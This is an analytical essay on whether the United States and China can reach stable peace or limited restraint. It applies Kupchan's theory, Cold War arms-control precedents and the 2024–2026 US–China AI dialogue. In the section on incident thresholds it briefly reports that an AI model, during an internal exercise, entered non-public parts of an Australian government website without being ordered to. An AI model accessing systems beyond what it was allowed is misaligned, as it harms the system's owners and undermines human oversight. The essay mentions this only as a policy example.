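Writing two months into Donald Trump's second term, Goddard argued that Trump had abandoned the policy of great-power competition, which he had helped create and Joe Biden had continued. She argued that he now wanted great-power collusion, in which strong leaders manage the world together and leave each other free within their own spheres. She cited his pursuit of a settlement with Vladimir Putin that bypassed the Ukrainians, his hopes for a broad agreement with Xi Jinping, and his threats against Canada, Greenland and Panama. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff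 had mused about sharing sea lanes with Russia, selling gas to Europe together and perhaps collaborating on AI.

Goddard expected the approach to fail for several reasons. Great powers have rarely agreed on where their spheres end. Roosevelt, Stalin and Churchill thought in 1945 that they could manage the postwar world together, but their countries were soon in conflict over Germany and later Korea. Supply chains and foreign investment now cross every such boundary. A bargain between leaders also hides ideological differences without removing them. Trump might not care what Xi does in China's sphere, but Goddard thought that pictures of China crushing Taiwan's democracy would turn many Americans against the arrangement.

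Excluded countries would resist as well. When the powers met at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818 to discuss Spain's rebellious colonies, they did not invite Spain. Goddard doubts that today's middle powers would tolerate being excluded, since they have their own trade agreements and security organizations, and India would be unlikely to accept an order that strengthened China along its border.

Two months of statements and phone calls are weak evidence of a settled strategy, and Goddard herself says that Trump's liking for concerts comes from impulse. Her essay is more useful for its distinction between a concert and collusion. She argues that the leaders of the original Concert were like-minded, jointly made rules of thumb about when to intervene and how to divide territory, and regularly discussed their common interests, while collusion consists only of deals backed by threats and bribes. She does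 not reject cooperation with Beijing or Moscow, and would welcome a revival of arms control.

By that standard, Haass and Kupchan propose a concert rather than collusion. They rule out conquest, and they include Japan and the European Union, which have the most to fear from a bargain among Washington, Beijing and Moscow. But little in their design would stop the concert from becoming collusion. Because it would take no votes, it could not overrule three members who decided a neighbour's future among themselves. Ukraine would have no seat in it, just as Spain had none in 1818.

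### Is the global concert consistent with the 2010 book?

Kupchan's 2010 account of stable peace is consistent with the global concert he and Haass proposed in 2021, because the concert aims at less. In 2010 he called compatible social orders and cultural commonality necessary for stable peace. The six powers that would manage world affairs together in the concert plainly lack both, but the concert isn't meant to make war unthinkable. Its members would keep their armies and their rivalries and agree on little beyond the basic rules of coexistence, which is a much shallower relationship than even a rapprochement.

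Admitting states by power, whatever their regime, also fits Kupchan's earlier view that Washington should judge other states by their conduct abroad. Haass and Kupchan offer the Concert of Europe as proof that powers with different ideologies can restrain one another. This is harder to reconcile with Kupchan's 2010 book, where he credits the Concert's success to the aristocrats who governed all five states. The Concert can be a good precedent only if aristocratic rule was not essential to its success, since the six powers in the proposal are ruled by elected politicians, Communist Party officials and a former intelligence officer.

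The Concert's precedent is probably more useful than the explanation for it, because the dates of the Concert's quarrels and decline fit the aristocracy argument badly. Rendall's rival explanation is that most of the powers were content with the existing order. This is close to the second precondition of 1991, which Kupchan could have used in 2021 instead of the conditions from his book. That precondition would have set a stricter requirement for membership than power alone. Russia had already annexed Crimea when Haass and Kupchan proposed giving it a seat, and it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine eleven months after their essay appeared.

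## The United States and China measured against the three conditions

Haass and Kupchan would give China a seat in their concert because of its power, whatever its government, society or culture. Kupchan had already considered in his 2010 book whether Washington and Beijing could go further and become friends. He wrote that differences in social order and culture do not make a Sino-American rapprochement "futile", but he thought it "unlikely to occur as easily and extend as fully" as the Anglo-American one (p. 413, quoted by Stacie Goddard in the roundtable by Taliaferro and colleagues).

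Goddard had good reason to find this vague, because on page 413 Kupchan treats two conditions as matters of degree, though elsewhere he calls them necessary. This version of his theory is weaker but more useful here, because it lets us ask how far short of each condition the United States and China fall.

His later writing on China deals more with the dangers of rivalry. In *A New Cold War Could Be Much Worse*, Kupchan (2023) warned that China and Russia together would confront the West with an autocratic bloc reaching from Europe to the Pacific. American forces would have to cover both ends of that bloc, and China's forces could already compete with them in the western Pacific. He urged Washington to keep up a constructive dialogue with Beijing. In his 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, he asks democracies and autocracies to tolerate each other, which requires much less of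 them than friendship does.

Wu recalls in *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* that President Nixon gave up containing China in 1972 and sought its help against Soviet expansion. China was then in the Cultural Revolution and had almost no private business, so the two countries' social orders were much further apart than they are now. A common enemy was enough to start a partnership, but it did not make them friends, and the partnership lost much of its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed.

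### What binds an American promise

The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it, or 67 if all hundred attend. In his 2010 talk, Kupchan worried more about the Senate than about foreign governments. He feared that President Obama would not find eight Republicans to support a new nuclear arms treaty with Russia, and that the Senate would refuse to consider a treaty banning nuclear tests. The Senate approved the first that December with thirteen Republican votes, but it has still not approved the second.

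Congress can also keep a president from delivering a concession. Kupchan's example was the Jackson–Vanik amendment, a trade restriction from the 1970s meant to make the Soviet Union let Jews emigrate. It still applied to Russia in 2010, nearly two decades after the Soviet Union dissolved. If Congress wrote limits on the sale of AI chips into law, a president who had offered to relax them in return for Chinese restraint might be unable to do so.

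Presidents can avoid the Senate by making executive agreements, but their successors can drop them just as easily. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without a two-thirds Senate vote. Donald Trump left both, Joe Biden rejoined the Paris agreement, and Trump left it again. Even ratification offers limited protection. The Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without asking Congress.

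That treaty did require six months' notice, which is useful when the other side would need years to build and deploy missiles. Such notice is less useful for AI, because a developer that had quietly prepared could train and release a much stronger model in that time.

American AI policy has changed as abruptly as climate policy. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025. ECFR's *After the rupture* reports that a year later his administration decided to withdraw from a number of international organizations it considered wasteful or harmful. A Chinese negotiator would have to assume that the next president might also abandon an AI agreement.

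The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will then be able to question officials, set the budgets of the agencies that test AI models, and obstruct concessions they dislike. But they will be well short of 67 Senate votes, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. An agreement could therefore face opposition from Congress at first and from the next president later.

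The United States partly meets the condition of institutionalized restraint. Its courts, elections and free press still let Beijing learn a great deal about what Washington intends. These checks can stop a president from making a promise, but they do less to stop the next president from breaking it.

### What binds a Chinese promise

In 2018 China's legislature removed the presidency's two-term limit, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023. His most powerful post, general secretary of the Communist Party, never had a formal limit. Beijing can therefore offer a better chance than Washington that the leader who makes a promise will still be in office several years later. But Xi is 73 and has named no successor, so nobody can say how long that advantage will last.

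Continuity also does not stop a leader from changing his mind. In September 2015, standing beside Obama, Xi said that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Within three years, American officials reported missiles there. China described its installations as defensive, and no opposition party or independent newspaper in China could press Xi on his earlier statement.

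Party colleagues could in theory punish Xi, as Khrushchev's did in 1964. Jessica Weeks argues that this is much harder when a leader controls the security services and senior appointments. Xi appears to control both, and has removed generals he had promoted himself. Susan Shirk, an American scholar of Chinese politics, described a return to personalistic rule as early as 2018. The party remains a large institution with its own procedures, and its leaders may constrain Xi in private. But Washington could not see those constraints, so they would give it no reason to believe his promises.

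Xi's subordinates check one another. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how he has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders rather than putting it under a single chain of command. This limits what any of them can do without him but does not limit Xi. Institutionalized restraint in Kupchan's sense is absent in China, or at least not visible from outside.

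The two governments have nonetheless become more alike. Clifford Kupchan, in *U.S.-China Relations*, observes that both now favour strong executive power and intervene heavily in industry, and he thinks this resemblance helps reduce mistrust. A Carnegie Endowment study (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, listing strongman rule and foreign policy made by cliques loyal to the leader among the domestic causes of conflict between major powers.

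The Carnegie study fits Charles Kupchan's theory better. He expects a country to feel safer when someone inside its rival can stop the rival's leader, and resemblance alone does not provide that check. Two presidents who can each reverse policy overnight may understand each other very well and still have good reason to worry.

### The agencies that would carry out an AI agreement

A binding promise is of little use if no agency can carry it out. The mid-2026 Asia Society report argues that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people with power are not the ones who can test frontier models.

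| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes, with no single state evaluator |
| Decide whether a model may be released | No agency; government review is voluntary | Cyberspace Administration, which clears AI services for public use |
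| Assess threats to national security | National Security Agency and the White House cyber office | Ministries of State Security and Public Security, and the army |
| Set industrial policy | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry |
| Negotiate abroad | Treasury and State Departments | Foreign and commerce ministries |

CAISI has the American government's largest group of experts in testing these models, but it depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and its position is insecure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for the AI developer Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. An executive order that month invited developers to give the government up to thirty days' access to their most capable models before release.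 The tests are classified and mainly concern hacking, so they would not cover everything an agreement with China might.

China's closest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. The association does not test models itself, though some of its members do. The Cyberspace Administration has real power over AI services, but it also helps control online information, and it has more expertise in content and data than in judging whether a model could help build a weapon. The foreign ministry represents China in international talks on AI but cannot give orders to any of the agencies that matter at home.

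American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue under the next president. The Asia Society report attributes this mainly to the delegations, which consisted of diplomats and White House staff without a technical institution supporting them. CAISI was founded under Biden with a different name and continued under Trump, which gives this explanation some support. But Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, so he might well have closed a channel between experts too.

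Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the new AI dialogue held its first session in September as part of a round of trade talks. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the launch, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent is close to Trump, which may matter more than expertise at the start. But the Treasury has a small staff for the task and has never had a major role in AI policy. Unless both sides bring in their specialists, the negotiators will have the authority to make an agreement but not the ability to run tests.

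### Party-led and investor-led economies

China's ruling party sets goals for the whole economy and expects private companies to serve them. In the United States, investors decide where most of the money goes, and the government tries to influence them. Kupchan expects such differences to cause trouble once two societies begin to mix. John Owen, who reviewed Kupchan in 2010, judged that China and the United States were far from similar in either culture or social structure.

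The two systems differ in whether a company can refuse the government. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in public. The National Development and Reform Commission now also intervenes when Chinese AI companies try to restructure abroad. Ownership explains less of the difference than one might expect, since DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, grew out of a private hedge fund, and Alibaba has shareholders around the world.

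In the United States, Anthropic insisted on guarantees about how the armed forces could use its model Claude, and the Pentagon responded by banning the model, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. Anthropic went to court, where it failed to get the ban suspended but could at least argue its case. Washington can also apply pressure through export-control law, which it used in mid-2026 to bar foreign nationals from another Anthropic model, Fable 5, because it feared that adversaries would get around the model's safeguards.

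Chinese companies do not always obey their government either. The Asia Society report notes that large technology firms have reportedly resisted official attempts to inventory their data, because the data is valuable to them. Both governments would therefore have to bargain with their own developers over a limit on AI, though Beijing would have more leverage.

On Kupchan's measures, the social orders are partly compatible. Both countries now have large private sectors, rich business owners and governments that increasingly favour industrial policy, which was not true in 1972. But the Chinese Communist Party allows no rival centre of power, so it would find it hard to accept large numbers of American companies, media and campaign groups, and many Americans would not welcome companies that answer to the party. Even the similarities may cause trouble, as Stephen Rock's theory suggests, because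 both countries want to sell AI to the rest of the world.

### Who would gain and who would lose

Closer economic ties have powerful supporters. According to *The Window Before the Workarounds*, the American chipmakers Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more in China than at home. In 2023 the industry's trade association, whose members account for 99 per cent of American chip revenue, warned that export controls could harm American companies without making the country safer. Supporters of trade have also had some success. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* reports that the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chip to China, and that Trump removed several officials who had argued for tighter controls.

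The likely losers include companies that the rivalry protects. Chinese chipmakers have gained customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing has been a national goal since 2020. As another example, Clifford Kupchan says China seems to be exporting finished magnets that contain the rare metals dysprosium and terbium while holding back the metals themselves. This keeps the profitable work in China and makes it harder for American companies to start making magnets.

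Societal integration, Kupchan's third phase, is reversing. Trade in goods between the two countries has fallen by 28 per cent since 2016. Over roughly the same period, China's share of American goods imports dropped from 21 to 9 per cent, and the American share of China's goods imports fell from 9 to 5 per cent. Some of the trade has only changed route, since American companies now buy more from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan.

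The Kupchan brothers disagree about how much the fall in trade matters. Clifford Kupchan thinks the present calm depends on each country's ability to disrupt the other's economy, and expects relations to become fragile as that ability fades. He concedes that interdependence has often failed to prevent war, but argues that today's trade is so large and complex that breaking it off would cost more than ever. Charles found in his cases that peace could advance while trade shrank. If he is right, the fall in trade removes a group that would defend a settlement but does not prevent the two governments from reaching one.

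A limit on AI would divide people differently than a trade agreement would. The table shows what each group could expect before any bargaining begins. The middle column is based largely on recent trade disputes, but the last column is a forecast, because the two countries have never tried a joint limit on frontier models.

| Group | Closer economic ties | A joint limit on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
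| American chipmakers | Gain Chinese customers | Lose sales if developers train fewer large models |
| American frontier developers | Little change, since they hardly operate in China | Lose speed and revenue, but less if the limit binds Chinese rivals equally |
| Chinese frontier developers | Gain better chips | Lose the chance to catch up if the limit freezes the present ranking |
| Chinese chipmakers | Lose protected customers | Lose some demand |
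| Security agencies in both countries | Lose influence over trade | Gain a role in testing, but may have to reveal what they know |

The American AI industry has already shown some resistance. The Asia Society report says that many companies are uncomfortable with classified tests, and that some people see even a voluntary review as the first step to a licensing system. Many American policymakers also judge any regulation by whether it would help China, and people who want restraint have less access to these policymakers. According to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground*, the think tanks that dominate AI policy in Washington focus mainly on staying ahead of China, and depend partly on government contracts and donors close to the defence industry.

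*The Window Before the Workarounds* is more hopeful, because it counts only about two dozen frontier organizations in the two countries combined. Trade rules, by comparison, had to reach some 50,000 exporters. The small number should make a limit easier to enforce, but it may also make one harder to adopt, because a few rich companies that each stand to lose a great deal can organize much more easily than the millions of people who would each become slightly safer.

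American and Chinese AI developers would resist limits on frontier AI because the limits would restrict what they can build at home. Kupchan's mechanism, in which closer contact provokes resistance, does not quite describe this opposition, since the two countries' developers have little contact. Making the two social orders more alike would not remove the developers' objection.

### How each side sees the other

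The United States and China lack cultural commonality as Kupchan defines it, because their populations differ widely in ethnicity, race and religion. Graham Allison, an American political scientist known for his work on rising powers, goes further, arguing that "civilizational incompatibility" makes the rivalry worse and rapprochement harder. Owen, thinking of America's friendship with Japan, doubted that culture predicts friendship well.

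Surveys show dislike on both sides. When the Pew Research Center questioned 3,605 American adults in March 2025, 77 per cent had an unfavourable view of China and 33 per cent called it an enemy. A year earlier the figures were 81 and 42 per cent. In late 2022 Tsinghua University surveyed more than 2,600 people in mainland China, and nearly six in ten had an unfavourable view of the United States. The Chinese figure is harder to interpret, because people living under censorship may give the answer they think is expected.

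Both surveys predate Trump and Xi's 2026 meetings, which may have softened opinion. The Stimson Center's *The Trump-Xi Summit Could Be a Positive Paradigm Shift* points out that Khrushchev's 1959 meeting with Eisenhower made him seem more human to some Americans. The effect did not last long. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and the two leaders' next summit collapsed.

Official descriptions of the rivalry have changed faster than public opinion. Under Biden, American officials often described it as one between democracy and autocracy. Trump's national security and defence strategies do not discuss China as a strategic rival, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* notes that his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, did not mention Taiwan in a major speech on Asian security in 2026, and that Trump has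 blamed Taiwan for tensions in the strait. Xi presents war between the two countries as avoidable. The Wire China's *The United States and China Are Leaving a Dangerous Vacuum* quotes him asking Trump in May whether they could overcome the "Thucydides trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to end up at war.

This resembles the new narrative of Kupchan's fourth phase, but so far few people have adopted it. ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop ‘Constructive Strategic Stability’)* contrasts Trump's praise of Xi with the Pentagon's description of China as a "pacing challenge" and with Congress's attacks on American universities for working with Chinese partners. Both governments also tell their citizens stories of national revival in which the other country is at best a competitor. A new American president could quickly return to the older language.

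The two governments have sometimes appealed to a common human interest when discussing AI. Both signed the declaration of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and in 2024 each co-sponsored the other's United Nations resolution on AI. China still makes such appeals and wants to host a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The United States has stopped making them. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. When the two presidents agreed a year later to hold talks on AI, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the subject simply as risks and benefits.

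Researchers in the two countries share a narrower kinship. Since October 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks on AI and national security. They have also published a joint glossary so that Americans and Chinese can tell whether they mean the same thing by a technical term. In March 2024 leading scientists from both countries met in Beijing and agreed on five things AI should never do, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons.

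These researchers are a little like the diplomats of the Concert of Europe, whom Guizot called a society of their own, but unlike those diplomats they do not conduct their countries' foreign policy. Many of the Chinese institutes are also close to the state, so American researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese colleague's view is personal or official. According to the Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISI, had not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers by mid-2026.

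## Limited restraint between rivals: US–Soviet arms control and US–China agreements on AI

The United States and the Soviet Union fell at least as far short of Kupchan's three conditions as the United States and China do. American courts and elections had no Soviet counterpart, the United States relied on private business while the Soviet Union planned its economy, and few Americans and Russians regarded each other as kin. The two governments still made many agreements about their weapons. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin explained that even two countries preparing to fight each other would want such agreements, to avoid a war that neither intends, reduce the destruction if war comes, and spend less on preparing for it.

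Agreements of this kind are examples of limited restraint, which removes one danger from a rivalry and leaves the rest. Each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can do so safely and gain from it. Kupchan's conditions explain how enemies stop making this assumption, so two states that meet none of them may still be able to agree on a particular limit.

Without trust, restraint depends heavily on how long cheating can stay hidden. Suppose two rivals each get 6 points a year while both keep a limit, 3 in open rivalry and 8 from cheating in secret, and that discovery brings a return to open rivalry. Compared with keeping the limit, a cheat discovered after one year gains 2 points and then loses 27 over the next nine years. A cheat discovered after eight years gains 16 points and then loses only 6 over the next two. Over ten years, cheating leaves a rival better off if it stays hidden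 for more than six. As Mearsheimer warned, the victim must also be able to survive the deception.

### Arms control between Washington and Moscow

Five agreements show how differently such bargains can turn out.

| Agreement | Signed | Main terms | How each side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 April 1972 | No developing, making or stockpiling of biological weapons | No inspections; a state could complain to the UN Security Council |
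| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 25 May 1972 | Warships avoid collisions and mock attacks, and signal their intentions | Crews could see each other |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 26 May 1972 | At most two sites for shooting down long-range missiles, with 100 interceptors each; one site from 1974 | Satellites |
| SALT I interim agreement | 26 May 1972 | Five-year freeze on launchers for long-range land-based missiles, with ceilings for submarines | Satellites |
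| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 8 December 1987 | Destruction of all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Satellites, and inspectors at factories and bases for 13 years |

The Incidents at Sea Agreement required the least of the two governments, since neither navy had to give up any ships. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Under the agreement, captains had to keep far enough away to avoid a risk of collision and could not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Breaches were easy to see and endangered both crews. Officers from the two navies also met regularly to review complaints, so most complaints never reached politicians.

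The negotiators made agreement easier by leaving out the hardest questions, such as submerged submarines and a fixed minimum distance between ships. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, where the governments disagreed about the right of passage, a dispute that rules for the high seas had not settled.

The ABM Treaty required each country to stay vulnerable to the other's missiles. If one built a shield, the other would build more missiles to get through it, and a government with a good shield might be tempted to strike first and rely on the shield to stop a weakened retaliation. Satellites could spot the large radars that a national defence would need. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the border areas where the treaty allowed radars of that type. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space,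 then admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

The treaty survived that breach because one radar could not defend the whole country and the Americans had found it years before it could work. It ended because the United States no longer wanted it and, in December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal so that he could build defences against smaller countries' missiles. By then the Soviet Union had been gone for ten years, and Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences for the withdrawal.

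SALT I shows the weakness of limiting whatever is easiest to count. The two countries could use satellites to count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, and the agreement froze only the number of launchers. By the mid-1970s the United States had 550 missiles with three warheads each, and the Soviet Union was deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles. Both countries could add thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement.

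The INF Treaty went much further. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, including 1,846 Soviet ones. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah, and both sides could inspect other sites at short notice. The complete ban also made cheating easier to recognise, because a single missile would prove a violation.

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. The end of inspections probably made cheating easier, though relations had also become much worse by then. The treaty is also not a pure case of limited restraint, because Mikhail Gorbachev was already trying to end the rivalry when he accepted intrusive inspections and unequal cuts. Leonid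 Brezhnev was not trying to end it when he signed the 1972 agreements on missiles.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, a seemingly civilian organisation that developed germ weapons as part of the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments grasped the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

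A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and a state that suspected Moscow could only complain to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Moscow kept its cheating secret for far longer than the six years that make cheating worthwhile in the example above. The United States could tolerate the deception because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack.

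The convention's history also includes a failed first offer, the kind of case that Seva Gunitsky found missing from Kupchan's book. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Moscow signed the treaty that followed and secretly expanded its programme. Nixon's step looks like unilateral accommodation, the concession that opens Kupchan's first phase, but he gave up fairly little, since American commanders had little use for germ weapons. Some Soviet officials reportedly believed that the American programme had continued in secret.

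None of these agreements required any of Kupchan's three conditions. They lasted when both governments feared the same outcome and could detect a breach in time to respond. They did not lead steadily to friendship. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the US Senate never voted on SALT II.

### US–China diplomacy on AI, 2024–2026

The diplomatic record on AI is much shorter and consists mostly of agreements to talk.

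| Date | Place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials hold a first government dialogue on AI and announce no agreement |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Presidents Trump and Xi agree that their governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | United States | Trade negotiators hold the first session of the new dialogue |
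| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | The presidents endorse the dialogue and agree to set up a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | The presidents agree, according to the American treasury secretary, that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI |

In Geneva the American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on technology. The statement in Lima six months later was more specific, and both governments published it. It required little change from either, because the United States had committed itself to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022 and neither country had announced any plan to let software launch a nuclear weapon.

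By May 2026 both governments had a more immediate reason to talk. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out before the Beijing summit that the newest American models were finding software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon do the same. Criminals could use either country's models against the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep such models out of the hands of "non-state bad actors" (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Agreement should be easier here than on most AI questions, because neither government has to fall behind the other to keep its models from criminals.

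On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that Trump and Xi had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue about it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Some websites reported that the two presidents had signed an AI safety pact in Beijing, which is much more than the official statement described. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) also found few major new deals at the summit.

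The rivalry continued throughout. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the United States sanctioned three Chinese satellite firms and several refineries around the time of the visit, and that the White House accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

Preparations took the summer. In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side and that China wanted technical rather than political talks. Beijing still had to decide which ministries to send. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods of testing models, but said China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also described a security dilemma in AI, in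 which each country seeks safety through a technological lead and both become less safe.

Global Times reported that the dialogue began in September as part of the trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive. Diplomats usually use such terms for talks whose content they do not want to disclose.

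At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments agreed on nearly the same text about AI but used different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants to replace it. The Chinese version called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In both versions, the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither version limited what companies or militaries could build.

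Trump did not want such limits. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that he posted during the visit that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development must always remain under human control. Xi's position sounds more restrained, but it may also suit China's interests, because a country that is behind loses less from limits than the country that is ahead. Bessent had told CNBC in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead.

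ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries. The article found no major breakthroughs, but it quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

Both governments had promised another exchange on AI in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had announced a separate date for the AI talks, and China's public summary did not list the topics Bessent had named (EconoTimes,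 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government's account of the summit mentions a separate session for specialists, and it is unclear whether one took place that month.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement on military AI in a television interview the day after the summit. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

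The Chinese account does not confirm this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no agreement about armed forces. Beijing may have chosen not to publish an agreement the presidents reached in conversation, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a specific commitment. Either way, China has not publicly made the promise that Bessent attributes to Xi. Both governments had endorsed the Lima statement, although it covered only nuclear weapons.

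Bessent's wording also leaves unclear how much the commitment covers. "Any military decisions" would include a drone choosing one truck to hit, whereas "major military actions" might include only the order to start a campaign. Suppose an officer approves an attack on a port and software then picks 200 targets there without further review. One government could say this complied with the agreement because a human approved the attack, while the other could call it a breach because no human was involved in choosing the targets.

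Outsiders cannot easily observe who approved a military strike. In this respect, the understanding is more like the Biological Weapons Convention than the rules for warships, although a false promise about human approval would be less dangerous than a hidden stock of anthrax. Both armed forces also have their own reasons to keep commanders in charge, so they may largely do what Bessent described even without an agreement.

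### When to raise the alarm

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared it to the Cold War's "red telephone", the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. A closer precedent is their September 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Its wording gave officers a rough idea of when to call, because it required each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war.

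The United States and China have published no such threshold for AI. EconoTimes found that they also have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a technical failure could look like an attack.

An incident from June 2026 shows how hard it is to define an "AI incident". According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal exercise, and that it had found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. Under one definition, Washington should have told Beijing, because a model had got into a foreign government's system without anyone ordering it to, but under another, nobody outside Australia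 needed to know. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, Beijing would have had to decide within hours whether the entry was an accident or an American intrusion, and might have found an American explanation hard to believe.

A channel is also useful only if both governments respond when the other calls. In August 2022 China cancelled military talks with the United States, including talks on safety at sea, to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call. American and Soviet naval officers, by contrast, kept meeting through most of the worst years of the early 1980s. If Beijing treats the AI channel as a favour it can withdraw, it may not respond in the kind of crisis for which the two governments are creating the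 channel.

According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. This would suit China's stated preference for technical talks and let specialists agree on what counts as an incident before one occurs.

### The chip rule and Trump's rejection of global rules

On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, with a rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese developers that could not import the best Nvidia chips had been renting time on them in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms.

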